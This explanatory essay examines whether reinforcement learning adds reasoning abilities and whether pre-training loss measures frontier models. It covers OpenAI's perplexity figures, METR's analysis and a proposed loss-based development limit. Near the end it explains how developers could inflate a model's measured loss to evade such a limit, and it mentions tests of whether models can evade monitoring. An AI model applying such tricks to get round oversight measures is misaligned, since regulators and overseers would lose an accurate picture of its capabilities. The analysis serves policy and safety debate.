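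Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens responsible for the improvement. On 120 AIME problems, they compared Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter base model, with a version they had trained by GRPO. The base model wrote the answers, but they inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed, at about 4 per cent of positions. The trained model usually began with "Alright", so they also tested the effect of that word alone.

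| How the answer was written | Problems solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using the base model's preferred token where the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| The same, using the trained model's preferred token there | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The inserted tokens recovered about 90 per cent of the improvement, although the base model wrote everything else. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 per cent, probably because the base model's answers were more varied. This supports the view that the base model already had most of the skills it needed but lacked the ability to use them at the right time. Inserting the base model's own most probable tokens at the same positions helped much less, and making its already probable answers even more likely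 brought no consistent gain on these problems. Each inserted token also affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, so a few tokens could change its behaviour considerably, and the answers became almost twice as long.

Zhang and colleagues still described the question as unsettled in October 2026. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Suppose a problem requires four consecutive steps, and a model gets each one right 1 per cent of the time. It solves the problem once in 100 million attempts, which is effectively never. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the whole problem 66 per cent of the time. The model can now do something it couldn't do before, although one could say that training only made existing steps more reliable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* draws on a similar point.

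*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model earns no reward on the problems that most require new ways of reasoning, and argues that training with a curriculum can overcome this.

Reinforcement learning can add abilities, since AlphaZero learned Go from only wins and losses. For language models, short training runs on small models suggest that verifiable rewards mostly help models use existing skills more reliably and more often at the right moments. These runs can't show what happens after 100 million attempts. The starting point has also become harder to define. Lambert doubts that a true base model with little ability to reason step by step still exists, because developers now include worked reasoning in the text they use before reinforcement learning.

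Neither the pre-training loss nor the reward predicts how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that scaling laws for pre-training don't cover later training, while those for reinforcement learning assume a fixed starting model. It studies the two stages together in chess, where a program can check every move.

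### Goals that no one can score

All of this requires a program that can check for success. Whether the resulting abilities carry over to other work depends on how well models generalize. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models did so well on difficult tests but had much less economic effect than their scores suggested. For example, a model might fix one bug by introducing another, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

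Sutskever suspected that the choice of training tasks was partly to blame. In pre-training, developers use all the text they can get, but for reinforcement learning they have to choose which tasks to build, and they may base these on the tests they want the model to do well on. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Most people would expect a better career for another student who practises for only 100 hours and also does well.

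People also learn without an external score. Sutskever said a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours because a learner can sense how well the lesson is going. He attributes this to a robust inner value function, which in people may depend on emotions. He recalled reading about a man who took hours to choose his socks after brain damage left him without emotions, though he could still solve puzzles.

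If Sutskever is right, developers can't expect training on mathematics and code to produce good judgement in general. They would have to find a way to score each kind of work they care about, or build models that generalize better. Researchers have seen some progress in the year since his remarks. Millidge said in September 2026, on Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that reinforcement learning already produces some generalization in practice. He thought it possible but unlikely that models would remain excellent only at tasks that people had turned into tests or training environments. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the same episode that models still had worse judgement than people in some areas and couldn't check their own work well enough.

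Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The gap can widen even if models improve at both, as long as they improve faster at the tasks a program can check. Still, it suggests that developers can't rely on progress in mathematics to bring equal progress in, say, choosing which research question is worth pursuing.

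Some goals are hard to write down but easy to judge. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the example of a backflip. Few people could define a good backflip in a formula, but most can say which of two is better. Developers can train a model on such comparisons, which extends reinforcement learning well beyond mathematics and code, but the model learns to satisfy the judges, who can be wrong.

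The hardest goals to train for are those that nobody can judge in time, such as setting up a research programme that will produce useful results in 20 years. This obstacle is more practical than the one facing the reward hypothesis, because even if a number could express such a goal, nobody could supply it during training. Models have to learn about these goals from what people have written, or generalize from tasks that someone can score. Pre-training helps because its text includes the plans and reasoning of people who pursued such goals. But the loss rewards a model for predicting what those people wrote, whether or not their plans were good.

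## Loss as a measure of the most advanced models

Most of the evidence on how well the loss predicts abilities comes from small or openly available models, because the leading companies rarely publish the losses of their best models. OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki gave the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5. He argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He admitted that competitors would learn more about OpenAI's position from the figures, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic published a loss curve for its Claude models twelve days later.

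If most AI methods use the intelligence of a trained predictor, as Pachocki thinks, then better predictors explain much of the progress elsewhere in AI. The loss also has a practical advantage over most tests, which stop being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

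### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured the models on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, which are approximate. The third column below gives the probability a model would have to assign to every correct token to get the same loss.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Equivalent probability of each correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
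|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | A forecast of further transformative capabilities |

The conversions use natural logarithms, as Raschka does when explaining the chart. Small differences in loss add up over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 assigns a 1,000-token file about 10⁶⁵ times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

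The last row is a vague forecast. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities in that range but can't tell from the loss which ones. On the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on this scale. OpenAI noticed the link between a loss of 0.76 and mathematics only afterwards. That link comes from one company's models, and later training presumably contributed to the results, so another company's model with the same loss might not produce them.

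Pachocki adds that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, doesn't lower perplexity. A model has to give its probabilities for the next token immediately in a perplexity test, but in use it may first write thousands of tokens of reasoning. The quality of that reasoning can determine whether it solves a problem.

### What one company's code can show

Using the same text for every model helps because the entropy of the text is then the same for all of them. If the models split the text into the same tokens, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 means the excess loss fell by 0.15. A private codebase is also less likely than a public benchmark to have been included in the training data by accident.

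This comparison can't show how much of the excess remains, and so how close these models are to perfect prediction, because nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code. If the entropy is 0.4 per token, the excess fell from 0.51 to 0.36, or by 29 per cent. If it is 0.6, the excess fell from 0.31 to 0.16, or by 48 per cent.

The result also depends on which text is used for the test. Ivanov, a researcher who tested the measure on other models, reports the criticism that recent models train with more focus on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general progress. Similarly, in the comparison of models trained on C4 and RedPajama, training on the collection with more code lowered the loss on code without making models better at choosing the ending of a story. A codebase also has its own conventions, so a model trained on other parts of it would predict the held-out part better without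 necessarily being better at anything else.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 reasoning models with publicly available parameters on web text, code and miscellaneous data created after the models were trained. Results from the three sets were strongly correlated, and his main findings hardly depended on which one he used, so testing on code is less likely to be a serious problem in general. But each set combined three datasets, and individual datasets didn't always agree as closely. OpenAI used text from a single codebase, and Mowshowitz notes that the company admits it had only a small amount of held-out data.

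Mowshowitz also passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If GPT-4 splits a file into 10,000 tokens and predicts them with a total loss of 9,100, its loss is 0.91 per token. A model that predicts the same file equally well but splits it into 9,500 tokens has a loss of 0.96 per token. If the new tokenizer produced fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, an uncorrected chart would understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would avoid this, and Ivanov made a correction for the same purpose.

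This is one reason why comparing the heights of different companies' curves reveals little. Mowshowitz also objects that perplexity misses "at least half the picture" because it leaves out later training. He still finds the figures highly useful, because he thinks what matters most at first is how the loss changes within one family of models.

### Seven times faster

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of them, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026, written with Tom Cunningham). It plots the losses against the models' release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91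 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

OpenAI's chart also included an unreleased internal model. The fit left that model out, so the acceleration doesn't depend on it. Mowshowitz describes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model.

The size of the acceleration depends heavily on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. A ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. If the recent rate is 0.156, an earlier rate of 0.039 would make the ratio four, and an earlier rate of 0.016 would make it ten. Both earlier rates are slow, and it would be hard to choose between them on a chart of 13 models.

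A straight line also fits the earlier years poorly. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then, as Mowshowitz points out, barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025. GPT-5.5, which came after the breakpoint, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so part of the recent fall only returned the loss to a level that OpenAI had already reached with a larger model. The curve depends on the size of the models a company chooses to release as well as on the quality of its methods.

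Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the shape is real and offers an ordinary explanation, which gw thinks METR was wrong to leave out. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated, and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which was enough time for another big training run, since outside estimates are that the largest runs take three to four months.

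gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. It has some support from Anthropic's curve. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly so, and that part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. A company that had never stalled would have no backlog to release. If gw is right, OpenAI's curve should flatten again once the backlog is used up. If research itself has become faster, for example because AI does more of it, the steep fall should continue. A few months of data can't distinguish the two.

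Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the amount of computation used in training. That plot would also help show whether OpenAI's 2026 models improved only through more computation or also through better methods. If the methods were better, the new models should lie below the old models' curve rather than continue it. The distinction matters because progress doesn't always come from more computation. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, far less than outsiders had estimated.

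### GPT-4o and o3

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's response in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls the loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he objects to basing a limit on it, because it leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning.

His best evidence combines OpenAI's losses with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation, created this index to combine the results of many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic calculates its own version, which is the source of the widely repeated comparison between GPT-4o, with a score of 127, and o3, with 149. Faisal gives these figures from Kaplan's post:

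| Model | Pre-training loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three losses are nearly the same, between about 0.902 and 0.904, as one would expect if OpenAI had built all three models on the same base model or on very similar ones. Yet the score rises by 22 points across these models. In one of the fits quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's scores, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by 15.5 points a year up to the release of Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, a rise of 22 points would take almost a year and a half.

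GPT-4.5 had the opposite mismatch, predicting OpenAI's code better than the other three models but scoring 12 points below o3. A developer who ranked the four models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first and placed o3 level with GPT-4o.

The pattern also appears in Anthropic's models, which makes it less likely to be a peculiarity of OpenAI's code or training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that the loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A better base model is a better starting point for later training, and GPT-4.5 did score 10 points more than GPT-4o, but how much a model improves from there depends on that training.

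Two features of the index limit the comparison. Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, so outsiders can't reproduce its scores, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns that they aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The index also measures the kinds of task for which someone has written a benchmark, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score. A test of how much a model knows about obscure subjects might favour GPT-4.5 over o3. The comparison refutes the idea that the loss alone determines what a finished model can do, but o3's score of 149 doesn't fully describe its abilities.

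### Two trends that break at different times

The loss and the index have sped up at different times, which suggests that they don't measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best public ECI score began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Reasoning models arrived and reinforcement learning increased at roughly the same time, while OpenAI's pre-training loss was almost flat. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no corresponding break in the ECI or in its own capability index.

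METR had expected one. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested in a note of 5 December why it might be missing. They think models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how effectively they use many. A model that can plan, check its work and start again gets more out of 10,000 tokens of reasoning than one that rambles. Using tokens more effectively can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays the same, since both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. OpenAI's models have differed over time in their balance between these two abilities.

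This explanation fits the figures for o1 and o3 well. It can explain 2026 only if gains from using many tokens slowed just as the loss began to fall faster, so that the total kept rising at about the same rate. That is possible, but METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a kind of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. The indices might also have missed some of the improvement. Their scales depend on assumptions about how to combine different tests, and a fall of 0.1 in the loss may not add the same number of points when the loss is 0.9 as when it is 0.8.

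The industry-wide trend also hides differences between companies. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. nostalgebraist asks why this second acceleration should be attributed to AI systems that help with research, rather than to Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later.

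Estimates of that second acceleration also depend heavily on where the breakpoint is placed. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the growth in Anthropic's scores rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the breakpoint one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Anyone comparing the timing of breaks in two measures has to allow for this much uncertainty in each.

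### A limit defined by loss

Pachocki wants to use perplexity to slow development at chosen points. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits, based on the loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A limit on the loss alone would be a strict test of whether the loss summarises a model's capabilities. If it does, the models that the limit permits should be less capable than those it rules out.

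Among OpenAI's past models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. On that reading, the limit would have had little effect on most of that progress.

Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would leave untouched. For his 19 open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted the formula

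ECI score = a − b · log-perplexity of the base model + c · release date

The constant c gives the yearly improvement among models with the same perplexity, which was 6.9 points. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the share of progress that didn't require a lower perplexity was

6.9 / 13.3 = 52%

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 to 75 per cent. By this estimate, freezing the loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The formula also accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, so the loss is still useful if one also knows a model's release date. The date is a proxy for everything developers had learned by then about later training.

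The share probably isn't constant. It must have been much higher than 52 per cent at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the loss hardly changed. It could also rise under a limit, since companies that couldn't improve their base models would put more effort into other improvements. Ivanov isn't sure that his result would apply to the leading companies in that situation. According to Faisal, Kaplan worries that they would pre-train smaller models and rely on heavier and potentially less safe reinforcement learning. Anthropic also objects, according to Lorica, that companies could spend the wait finding better ways to train, so that the next model would improve even more once the limit rises.

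Companies might also manipulate the loss. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a high one, which is easy to produce. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains the letter, however capable the model is otherwise. A subtler change would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose a certain symbol makes up one token in a thousand, and a developer changes the model so that it always gives this symbol a probability of only 10⁻⁶⁰. Each occurrence then adds about 138 to the total loss, which raises the average loss per token by 0.14. A model with a loss of 0.76 would appear to have a loss of 0.90, the same as GPT-4o.

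An inspector who looked at the loss on individual tokens would notice this trick at once, but would find it harder to object to a developer who had other reasons for a choice that raised the loss. In the weight decay experiments, a setting that slightly worsened the pre-training loss gave a model that did better after fine-tuning. A company could adopt such a setting in good faith and end up with a more capable model whose loss was further from the limit. It could also move some of its training text from pre-training to a later stage and measure the loss before that stage began.

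Supporters of the proposal mostly compare it with the alternatives. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind METR's analysis, called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wasn't sure it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than a limit on computation. Such a limit would miss gains in efficiency, which a lower loss reflects. Mowshowitz agreed that perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures, and called on Anthropic to either publish its own or explain its objections and name a concrete alternative.

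Kaplan's post did all three. Anthropic's curve runs from the first Claude model to its most capable internal system, but it uses the company's own data and units, so only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's. Instead of a single limit on the loss, Kaplan proposes using a capability score taken after all training, such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade its monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the figures. A limit based on the ECI would reflect the difference between GPT-4o and o3, though a developer could stay under it by not training a model on the kinds of task in the index. The loss was never designed to capture evasion of monitoring or the speedup of AI research, so developers would have to test for these separately even if every company published its perplexity.
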